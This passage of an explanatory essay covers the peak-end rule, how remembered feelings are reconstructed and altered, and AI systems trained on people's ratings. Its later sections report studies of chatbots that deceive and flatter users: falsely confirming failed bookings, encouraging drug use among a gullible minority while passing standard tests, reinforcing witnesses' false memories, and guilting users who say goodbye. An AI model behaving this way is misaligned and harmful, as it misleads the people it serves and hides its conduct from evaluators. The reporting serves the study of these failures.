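The remembered best can only go up. After 100 visits, it will typically be about 2.3, more than four times the average payoff at that restaurant. At T = 1/8, the chance of trying the other restaurant on the next visit is then about one in 100 million, so the person will probably never find out that it is better. At T = 1/2, the chance is about one in 100. It shrinks with more visits, but slowly enough that the person will eventually try the other restaurant, and Mitsokapas and Harris find that one try is often enough to stop them being stuck at the worse one.

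With almost no noise, about half of the people in the model settle permanently on the worse option, and the average payoff is 0.75 instead of 1. When T is at least 1/2, nearly everyone eventually ends up with the better option. But much more noise slows this down, because people keep choosing almost at random.

The lock-in depends on people remembering the best payoff. Someone who remembered the average instead would value the worse restaurant at about 0.5, however often they went. Even at T = 1/8, they would try the other one about once in every 55 visits and eventually learn that it was better.

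The model leaves out the ending, but Mitsokapas and Harris expect that including recent experiences would change how much noise people need, not the overall result. The assumption that payoffs have no upper limit matters more. If there is a limit, the remembered best eventually stops growing, and the best amount of noise shrinks toward zero over time. A limit is probably more realistic for meals, so a real customer may be stuck for a long time but not forever.

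Noise helps in this model because the better restaurant also tends to have the better peaks. It would not help someone choosing between a restaurant where every meal is a 5 and one where each meal has a one in ten chance of being a 9 and is otherwise a 1. The second averages 1.8, but anyone who remembers only the best meal will prefer it once they have had a 9, however many times they try both.

Mitsokapas and Harris suggest that an outside organization could help people choose better by disrupting their habits or by changing the payoffs of their first few visits. A business could use the same method against its customers by making the first visits unusually good and then spending less on the later ones.

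## Changing how an episode is remembered after it is over

What happens after an episode can change how people remember it. A business that wants better ratings can therefore arrange a good ending and also try to improve the customer's memory after they have gone home.

This can work because people asked how they felt months ago rebuild the feeling rather than retrieve a stored score. They draw on the details they still recall and on their present view of what the event meant for them, which psychologists call an appraisal (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2018, *Bias in Predicted and Remembered Emotion*). As details fade over time, they rely more on the appraisal.

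Their review describes a study by Safer, Levine and Drapalski. Students who had learned that they did well on an exam remembered being less anxious beforehand than they had been, while students who had learned that they did badly remembered being more anxious. The grades came after the exam, so they could only have changed the memory. The errors also seemed to affect students' plans, since the more they overestimated their anxiety, the harder they planned to study for the next exam.

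Levine (1997), in *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, had already found this kind of shift outside the classroom, among supporters of Ross Perot, who abruptly pulled out of the US presidential race in July 1992. After he withdrew, 227 supporters rated their emotional reactions, and 147 recalled those reactions after the November election. Their errors tended to match what they had come to think of Perot in the meantime, and were not simply exaggerations of the feelings they had reported. Levine and Safer (2002), in *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotions*, attribute such errors to people updating the memory of a feeling to fit their later experience and goals.

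Suppose a person's report of a past episode is a weighted average of the original feeling and what the person would now expect to have felt. Someone whose pain was an 8 out of 10, but who now expects such procedures to be a 4, will report 7.2 if the original feeling has 80% of the weight and 5.6 if it has 40%. Anyone who can change the person's expectation can change the report, and has more influence once the details have faded and the original feeling has less weight.

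Real memories do seem to mix past and present in this way. *Overestimating the intensity of negative emotion in autobiographical memory* (2024) analyzed people's memories of the September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. The intensity they remembered correlated with both what they had reported at the time and how they felt when they were asked to remember. They generally remembered feeling worse than they had, but in the pandemic data, people whose well-being had improved more made smaller errors. *Sources of Bias in Memory for Emotional Reactions to Brexit* suggests that a new appraisal changes how people currently feel about an event, which in turn biases their memory of how they felt at the time.

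Some parts of a remembered feeling are harder to change than others. According to Levine and colleagues, a month after Barack Obama's election victories in 2008 and 2012, people remembered quite well how intense their feelings about the result had been. They were much less accurate about how they had felt in general, which also depends on how long the feeling lasted and on their overall mood. Customers who are asked to rate a whole stay are making a judgment closer to this less reliable kind.

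### Advertising after the product

Grades and election results change memories without anyone intending it. In 1999, the marketing researcher Kathryn Braun tested whether advertisers could change memories deliberately. People drank orange juice that she had spiked with salt and vinegar to make it taste terrible, and some then watched advertisements for it. According to Chicago Booth's *Accentuate the Positive*, those who saw the advertisements remembered the juice as tasting good.

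People saw the advertisements after drinking the juice, so the advertisements could change only what they remembered or what they were willing to say, and an experiment like this cannot easily separate the two. If they had seen the advertisements first, they might have expected to enjoy the juice and actually enjoyed it more, which would have been a real improvement in moment utility. The delay was also short, so the result does not show that the better memory would last until the next trip to the store.

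A Chicago Booth article describes the economist Jesse Shapiro's model of how much firms will advertise if advertising affects how customers remember a product. A juice company that judges its product by customers' ratings can use this kind of advertising instead of improving the recipe, although only a better recipe makes the juice better to drink.

### Telling children how little it hurt

Bruck, Ceci and colleagues (1995), in *I Hardly Cried When I Got My Shot!*, tried to change children's memories of pain by talking to them. They analyzed data from 75 children, about five years old, who had just had a vaccine injection at their pediatrician's office. Once each child had calmed down, a research assistant told the child either that the shot hadn't seemed to hurt, that it had seemed to hurt a lot, or only that it was over. She also read the child a story in which a mother gives the same message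 to a child who has fallen out of a tree.

A week later, an assistant who did not know what each child had heard visited the children at home. They showed how much the shot had hurt by choosing among five piles of poker chips, and how much they had cried by pointing to one of six faces. The average pain ratings in the three groups were 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6, so the message seemed to make no difference to how much pain the children reported. The average crying rating was 2.9 among children who had heard that the shot didn't hurt and 3.6 among those who had heard that it did. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 25 children per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

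Bruck and colleagues suggest that a minute or two of talk was too little to matter. According to diaries the parents kept, a third of the children who had been told that the shot hurt also heard later from someone else that they had been brave or that shots don't hurt, and a third of those who had been told that it didn't hurt later heard the opposite. Most of the children were also sore for two or three days, which would have reminded them of the pain.

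About eleven months after the injection, the researchers tried again with 66 of the children. A new interviewer visited each child three times over two weeks. She told about half of them that the doctor and the assistant remembered them being brave and not crying at all, whether or not this was true. "It was like it didn't even hurt you at all," she added. She told the other children nothing about how they had reacted. On a fourth visit, five days after the third, the children rated the injection again.

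| Average rating | One week after the injection | About a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt, children told they were brave | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Hurt, other children | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Crying, children told they were brave | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Crying, other children | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Both groups remembered less hurt than they had reported a week after the injection, so some of the change came with time alone. But the rating fell by 1.8 among the children who had heard how brave they were and by 0.8 among the others. The praised children happened to start with slightly higher ratings, which may exaggerate this difference. Even so, their final ratings were lower than the other group's by 0.6 for hurt and 0.9 for crying, which is a noticeable effect on scales of five piles and six faces.

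The experiments don't show why the later attempt succeeded when the earlier one failed. The children heard the message three times instead of once, and they had had most of a year to forget the details. The interviewer who collected the final ratings had also spent three visits telling the children how brave they had been, so some may have given the answer she seemed to want without remembering the injection any differently. A hospital that collected ratings in the same way would record an improvement whether the children's memories had changed or only their answers.

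Bruck and colleagues did not test the opposite message a year later, because they thought it unethical to convince children that an old doctor's visit had been very painful. Their results therefore don't show whether memories are as easy to make worse as to make better.

### Teaching parents to talk about pain

Clinical researchers have since tried to help children by changing how they remember pain. Pavlova, Pirwani and colleagues (2023), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Parent-Led Memory-Reframing Intervention*, report that up to a quarter of children remember more pain than they described at the time, and that these children tend to have more pain and distress at later procedures. A child's memory of pain predicts later pain better than the original pain does. These memories may matter most after an operation. Pavlova, Lund and colleagues (2022), in *A memory-reframing intervention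 to reduce pain in youth undergoing major surgery*, report that 3% to 22% of young people develop chronic pain after surgery, and that an exaggerated memory of the pain is a risk factor.

Melanie Noel, Maria Pavlova and their colleagues therefore teach parents how to talk with a child after the procedure. Parents learn to focus on anything good that happened that day and to avoid words like "scared" and "painful". They correct the child if he or she exaggerates how bad it was, praise the child's bravery and talk about what helped. In the 2023 trial, instructors told parents not to lie and to acknowledge real distress if the child remembered it, whereas Bruck's interviewer told children that they hadn't cried, whether or not they had.

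In a trial with young children having their tonsils out, those whose parents had learned the approach remembered the pain more accurately or more favorably than other children did. Pavlova and colleagues describe the effect of such programs on children's memories as medium-sized, with the program explaining about 7% of the variation in remembered pain that other factors did not.

The 2023 trial tested the program on children getting two COVID-19 vaccine injections about nine weeks apart. It randomly assigned 74 families, whose children were four and a half on average, to three groups. All the parents received advice on reducing needle pain, such as distraction and numbing cream. One group also received a pamphlet and video about how to talk about the injection afterwards, and another received these plus a conversation of about 16 minutes with an instructor. Roughly a week after the first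 injection, researchers who did not know which group a child was in asked how much it had hurt and how scared the child had been.

The groups did not differ detectably in remembered pain (P = 0.16) or remembered fear (P = 0.83), or in the pain and fear the children reported at the second injection. But the trial was too small to settle the question. Pavlova and colleagues had calculated that they needed 158 children and planned to recruit 300, but funding ran out when they had enrolled 77 families. The program accounted for 5% of the remaining variation in remembered pain, close to the earlier 7%, so it may work about as well for needles as for surgery. However, that percentage measures only the size of the difference between the groups, and would be the same if the children in the program had remembered more pain. Nobody observed the conversations at home, and although 82% of the parents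 in the program said they had talked about positive things, it is unclear how often.

Pavlova (2023), in the thesis *Parent-Child Reminiscing in the Context of Procedural and Postsurgical Pediatric Pain*, concludes from three trials that the program changed how young children remembered surgical pain but not needle pain. This accurately reflects which results were statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the program affects memory of the two kinds of pain differently.

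Fear may be harder to change than pain. Pavlova and colleagues write that earlier trials with dental injections, surgery and lumbar punctures (where a doctor puts a needle into the lower back) did not reduce remembered or anticipated fear. But *Parent–Child Reminiscing about Past Pain as a Preparatory Technique*, a review of the same field, reports that the lumbar-puncture trial reduced distress before the procedure in children with cancer. The two descriptions may refer to different measures.

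In all of these trials, a memory counts as a success if it is either accurate or too favorable. Suppose a child felt pain at level 5 but might otherwise have remembered an 8. A parent who brings the memory back to 5 has corrected a mistake, but one who brings it down to 2 has created a new one, although it may make the next appointment easier. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, but either way a rating collected after these conversations is a weaker measure of how well the hospital controlled the pain.

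### Sedation that blocks memory

A drug can create a much wider gap between what patients feel and what they remember. Midazolam, the sedative that most patients received in the 2003 colonoscopy trial, makes it hard to form new memories but does not relieve pain, so doctors often give a painkiller with it. A patient who gets plenty of midazolam and too little painkiller could wince through the whole procedure and say afterwards that it was fine. The drug acts during the procedure and leaves less to recall, whereas an advertisement or a parent might revise the memory later. A clinic that adjusted its doses to improve patients' later ratings could give more sedative when patients needed more pain relief. It would notice the mistake only if someone also recorded pain during the procedure.

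### False memories from chatbots

Psychologists have much more experience planting false facts than changing feelings. In the best-known experiment, researchers suggested to people that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and 25% came to report a memory of it. A larger replication found 35%, and a pooled analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, found 30.4%.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could alter witnesses' memories of a crime. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. One group then filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of these asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although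 they had arrived on foot.

Another group were asked the same questions by a scripted chatbot. A third group were asked them by a generative chatbot, a large language model that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then answered 25 questions about the video, and did so again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five misleading details that participants falsely remembered.

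| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Participants in that group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five misleading details (36.4%), compared with 1.08 in the survey group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.012).

The scripted chatbot did not differ detectably from the survey (P = 0.59), so asking the questions in a chat window probably added little. The generative chatbot's replies seem to have made the difference. When someone wrongly agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, it told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. A scripted chatbot that confirmed every mistaken answer might have done just as well,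 but the experiment did not test one. A language model, however, can produce such replies without anyone writing them in advance.

People who used the generative chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group (1.02 versus 0.48). Confidence in true memories was still much higher, averaging between 2.1 and 2.3 in all four groups.

Chan and colleagues emphasize that the false memories from the generative chatbot were as common a week later as they had been at first. But false memories became more common in the other groups, so the gap between the generative chatbot and the control group shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points, and the gap with the survey from 14.8 to 7.6. As people forgot the video, they made more of these mistakes even if nobody had misled them. One week is too short to tell whether the gaps would eventually close.

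Edited images could also plant false memories, but a picture does not necessarily make a suggestion more convincing. In the pooled analysis of eight studies, the rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when researchers included details about the person's own life, asked the person to imagine the event, and did not show a photo of it. Because these conditions occurred together, the figure does not isolate the effect of the photo. The studies also predate AI tools that can alter someone's own snapshots in seconds, so they are weak evidence about the effects of such pictures.

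### Facts, feelings and warnings

Chan and colleagues measured false memories of what the video showed, not of how it felt to watch it. A person can remember one accurately and the other poorly. The UCI School of Social Ecology describes a study of people's memories of the 2016 US presidential election that included people with highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to recall the events of one's own life in great detail. They remembered the facts of the election better than other participants did, but their memories of how Donald Trump's victory had made them feel were just as biased. Following the news closely and talking about politics were also linked to better memory for facts, while accuracy about feelings was linked to other factors.

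The same conversations can distort both, however. Bruck's interviewer told children how brave they had been, but she also falsely told some of them that the research assistant had given them the injection. Of the 34 children who heard this, 11 later said the assistant had given it, compared with one of the other 32. Among the misled children, 38% said the assistant had also given them a checkup, which nobody had told them. None of the other children said so. The misled children had apparently inferred that someone who gives injections would also do checkups.

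So a chatbot could plausibly change how people remember feeling. The interviewer's main tools were agreement, praise and repetition, all of which a chatbot can supply. But the experiments that deliberately changed remembered feelings used advertisements and human conversation, and they were small. Bruck's second experiment compared the feelings of 63 children, and the vaccine trial had fewer than half the participants it needed. Chan and colleagues' study is better evidence that confirming people's mistakes makes those mistakes persist than it is evidence about emotion.

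It is also uncertain how long a changed feeling lasts. Bruck's final interview was only five days after the last session, and the vaccine trial tested memory about eight days after the injection. Levine's research suggests that a change could last as long as the new appraisal does. A child who comes to think "I'm good at getting shots" may keep remembering the injection as mild, while one who only wanted to please the interviewer may not.

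Neither Bruck nor Chan tested whether a warning would help. The closest thing to a warning was in Bruck's first experiment, where many children heard the opposite message from their parents or friends, which may be partly why the researchers' message had so little effect. Contradiction seems less likely to work if people have to notice the problem themselves, because some children in that experiment heard a description completely at odds with how they had just behaved, and none of them objected.

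A warning would probably help people correct a remembered fact more than a remembered feeling. A witness who learns that some questions were misleading can reconsider whether there was a car, and the police can check the video. A patient who learns that a nurse played down the pain can't work out how much more it hurt than they remember, unless someone recorded their ratings during the procedure.

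## What AI systems trained on people's reactions have done

An AI system trained on people's ratings could learn to give conversations a good ending and a poor middle, for the same reason a spa might do so with a massage. No published experiment appears to have shown a system learning this strategy, but researchers and companies have observed similar behavior. Language models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to lie to those users, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too much, and companion apps often respond to a goodbye by making people feel guilty or curious. It is not always clear that people's reactions caused the behavior.

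### How reactions enter training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. The company first trains a base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals score the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The model's final behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

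OpenAI also uses people's reactions to decide whether to release a new version. It first gives the version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If the company favors versions that people use more, it selects for engagement even if no training signal measures engagement.

A thumbs-up normally applies to a single response, so it is closer to a record of moment utility than to an overall rating of a film or a colonoscopy, and the peak-end rule has little bearing on it. It can still mislead, because a response can please someone and be wrong. A rating of a whole conversation is a retrospective report, so the conversation's peak and end could affect it a great deal. Time spent in an app records only behavior, and people can spend a long time there without enjoying it.

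### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model learns when training rewards it for pleasing users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that behaved well in nearly all of their settings. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

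In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated supportive replies highly. The model learned to encourage them, even though its original training had taught it not to.

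This is not very surprising, since the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The small number of such users needed is more surprising. Williams and colleagues repeated the drug-use setting and others like it with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

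Arithmetic shows why. Suppose 2 users in every 100 give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and the other 98 only to sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up, one that encourages everyone gets 2, and one that gives each group what it likes gets all 100. In the experiment, the model could identify the groups from descriptions of the users' characters, which implied that some were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

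Standard tests did not catch this behavior. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the model scored no differently from the original on tests of flattery and toxic language. Adding examples of safe behavior, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful replies but improved the model's test scores.

Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. It might, for example, ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering out obvious manipulation can leave a subtler form as the best way to get a good rating.

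The lie about the booking resembles a good ending because the customer leaves satisfied and discovers the problem later. But it misleads the customer about a fact rather than a feeling, so feedback collected after the travel date would expose it.

The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of real people with similar reactions would be enough. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' approval can lead models to mislead the evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. Neither study shows how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves.

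### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

About five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

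The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company noted that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. But the update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

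People's reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call."

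In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies that please people at first and annoy them later. But people judge their long-term satisfaction by looking back over many conversations, so their ratings depend on memory more than a thumbs-up for a single reply does. If OpenAI used such ratings in training, the peak-end rule would matter more than it did for the update that went wrong.

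### Manipulation on instruction

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) had both human participants and a control group, whereas the GPT-4o episode had no control group and the study by Williams and colleagues had no human participants. Its nine experiments, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, mainly tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias, whereas rational persuasion relies on evidence that the person can examine.

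Participants first rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that favored one side. The model's hidden goal was to move people toward one option. In one version of the experiment it was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, including by committing money.

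The model used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and it could change what people believed and did. The results differed between subjects and countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so a company that searched its transcripts for manipulative phrases could miss the conversations that had the most effect.

Participants also gave their general impressions of the chatbot before the researchers explained what the experiment was about. They were much like customers filling in a survey about a salesperson. They didn't yet know that the chatbot had a hidden goal, so a good rating doesn't show that it treated them fairly.

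These experiments measure what a model can do to people when researchers instruct it to influence them. They don't show what a model would learn from people's ratings, because the researchers gave the model its hidden goal.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

The most direct evidence about how AI conversations end comes from companion apps, in which people chat with an artificial friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was above half in some of the longest ones.

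They then tested 200 goodbyes on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

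The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, 31% received a manipulative reply. The "nearly half" in the closing discussion doesn't match the counts. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it could stop the user from going.

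De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Most of the apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, which gives their developers a motive to prolong conversations. But on three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a language model playing a possessive character might beg the user to stay even if nobody had trained it to keep people talking. Flourish, which is marketed as a wellness app, shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressing them to stay.

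### What the manipulative replies did to users

De Freitas and colleagues also ran three experiments with 3,458 adults (the abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye as instructed. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

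In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 s | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 s | 43 |
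| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 s | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 s | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 s | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 s | 70 |

The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the second row. The average number of messages rose by 3.37, more than 14 times the 0.23 in the neutral group. The multiple is so large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral farewell. The hook kept people about 80 seconds longer, which is still a sizable effect for one sentence, although people would naturally ask what the "one more thing" was.

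Many of those who stayed did not want to. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Some were polite, including one person who offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" even though the chatbot had tried to restrain them.

Expected enjoyment did not seem to explain why people stayed. The second experiment compared the curiosity hook with a neutral farewell after a 5- or 15-minute conversation. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people rated how enjoyable it would be to continue at about 57 either way. The earlier conversation's length made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, anger also led people to send more messages and words but not to stay longer, which suggests short, annoyed replies.

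These questions were about the moment after the chatbot's reply. Nobody rated the conversation as a whole, so the experiments can't show whether a manipulative goodbye makes people remember the conversation as better or worse. The peak-end rule predicts that they would remember it as worse if the last thing they felt was anger.

The tactics that angered people also made them more likely to say they would quit the app. The increase was large among people who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user's arm or begged the user to stay. The curiosity hook did not have this effect, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. This may be partly because the neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now," and a warmer goodbye might have made the app more appealing. People who only imagine using an app may also mind the hook less than people who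 see it every evening.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2026 talk on the same research, De Freitas added that the hook works less well on people who see it as an attempt to manipulate them. That offers some protection, but the hook is harder to recognize as manipulation than a chatbot that pretends to grab the user's arm.

A company that tested these six replies and kept the one that held people longest would choose the curiosity hook. It would still choose the hook if it also rejected any reply that made people want to quit, which would rule out three of the others. If it instead kept the reply that led people to remember the conversation most fondly, it would probably choose a warm farewell and let them go.

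### Whether endings affect ratings of conversations

A chatbot built for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for chatbots that make casual conversation, gives some idea of the goodbye that ratings would favor. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018) describe the bot, which they built at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Tartan*. Users rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Amazon required the bot to stop at once if Amazon's software detected that a user wanted to leave, but the software often missed this and users had trouble ending the conversation. The team therefore added a script that asked users whether they wanted to stop and then said a few pleasant words.

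Conversations that ended with this script were rated 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off. On a typical rating of 3, that would be about a third of a point. Larionov and colleagues credit the script because they saw no other difference between the two sets of conversations. They argue that people's opinions depend heavily on what has just happened, so a pleasant goodbye makes the whole conversation seem better.

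But the team did not assign the script at random. Someone who is fed up may say "stop," which Amazon's software would recognize, while someone who enjoyed the chat may wind down in a way that only the script would detect. Users' moods also affected the ratings. People who told the bot at the start that they were in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher than people who said they were unhappy, a much larger gap than the goodbye might explain.

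The team also trained a program to predict ratings from the text of 15,576 conversations. Its typical error was 1.24 points when it saw only the second half of a conversation, 1.44 when it saw only the first half, and 1.04 when it saw the whole conversation. The second half therefore predicts the rating better, but Larionov and colleagues point out that when a conversation breaks down and the user quits, the breakdown is always at the end.

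*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) comes closer to the early experiments on the peak-end rule. Paid workers rated each of a chatbot's replies during a conversation and then rated the conversation as a whole. Ratings of later replies tended to have more weight in the overall rating, which the researchers take as a sign of a possible recency bias. This fits the "end" half of the rule, but the analysis weighted replies by their position, so it can't show whether the best or worst reply counts extra wherever it falls.

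The evidence on length is weaker still. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a paper on another Alexa Prize bot, reports that ratings rose with the number of turns in a conversation and eventually dropped off. People who like a conversation keep talking, so the rise could appear even if they ignored length when rating.

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) models people's happiness ratings from the sentiment of what they wrote to a chatbot. The model compares each message with the person's first response to the topic, and gives separate weights to the first message, the last one and the average of those in between. The model also predicted happiness fairly well among people who wrote in a journal instead (a correlation of 0.47). Because it averages the middle messages, it assumes duration neglect and can't be used to test it.

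None of these studies randomly assigned people to different endings while keeping the rest of the conversation the same, as Redelmeier and colleagues did with colonoscopies. The companion-app experiments varied the ending, but participants did not rate the conversation as a whole. Combining the two designs would be easy, but nobody seems to have done it.

### Whether a system has learned to neglect the middle

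There is even less evidence that a system has learned to exploit the ending of a conversation. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments had only one or two exchanges, too few to have much of a middle for people to neglect. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harmful behavior than the short conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

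Nobody rated the part of the companion app conversations that came before the goodbye, so a poor middle would have gone undetected. The new signal in the GPT-4o update came from ratings of single responses, and there is no obvious reason why these would train a system to produce its best replies at the end of a conversation.

A researcher could test whether a chatbot learns to exploit the peak-end rule by training it on people's overall ratings of long conversations while a separate group rated each reply as it came. If the overall ratings rose while the ratings of the middle replies fell, the chatbot would have learned to do so. The groups would have to be separate because rating every reply might change how someone judges the whole conversation.

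## Whether experience or memory should count

If a chatbot earned better overall ratings by making the middle of its conversations worse, it would clearly have harmed its users only if something besides their overall verdict matters. The same is true of a spa that saves its effort for the last minute. Anyone who thinks only memory counts could reply that the customers got what matters, a good memory.

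Kahneman raised the question in a 1994 lecture, which the blog post *Preferring more pain to less* (2013) quotes. He describes a doctor who has finished examining a patient in intense pain. Stopping now would bring instant relief but leave a permanently bad memory. Kahneman asks whether the doctor should seek the patient's consent to prolong the pain and so improve the memory. "When the experiencing self and the remembering self disagree," he writes, "whom are we to believe?"

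### How Kahneman's answer changed

Kahneman at first leaned toward the experiencing self. The philosopher Broome (1996) reports in *More pain or less?* that Kahneman could not bring himself to recommend unnecessary pain for the sake of a gentler ending, even though patients would judge the whole procedure less bad.

In "Objective happiness" (1999), Kahneman wrote that retrospective evaluations can produce "absurd preferences". He proposed measuring happiness from records of how people feel at each moment, without asking them for an overall judgment. *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, by the philosopher Alexandrova (2005), quotes his example of a woman named Helen, who was objectively happy in March if she spent most of her time on activities she would rather have continued than stopped. Kahneman thought that people "do not generally know how happy they are" and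 that governments should try to raise objective happiness instead of people's satisfaction with their lives.

The ratings are people's own reports, and "objective" describes only the rule for combining them. The label still causes confusion. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) notes that Kahneman called the balance of good and bad feelings objective, while the psychologist Ed Diener treated it as part of subjective well-being.

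In a chapter published in 2000, Kahneman took a more limited position, calling objective happiness only one part of the quality of life, though a significant one. He still thought it might be the right measure for comparing groups of people or valuing public goods such as tree-lined streets.

Five years later, Kahneman and Riis explicitly withdrew part of the 1999 view. They no longer regarded life satisfaction as just a flawed measure of objective happiness. They argued that people's evaluations matter in their own right because these evaluations influence decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. But they also thought it was a mistake to rely on evaluations alone, and used the French as their main example.

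The French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans. The gap is about as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans, which Kahneman and Riis found hard to believe. The French also describe themselves as less healthy than Americans, yet live about three years longer. Across 18 wealthy Western countries, the average health rating had almost no correlation with life expectancy (−0.03) but a strong one with life satisfaction (0.85). Perhaps the French are more negative when they evaluate things. This was only a hypothesis, because Kahneman and Riis had no data on how the French feel from moment to moment, but they argued that if the French do feel fine, those feelings should count for more than their low ratings.

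They did not always favor experience over evaluation, and they offered no general rule for when the two conflict. They thought dissatisfaction could matter more than mood within one country, because dissatisfied people organize to change things.

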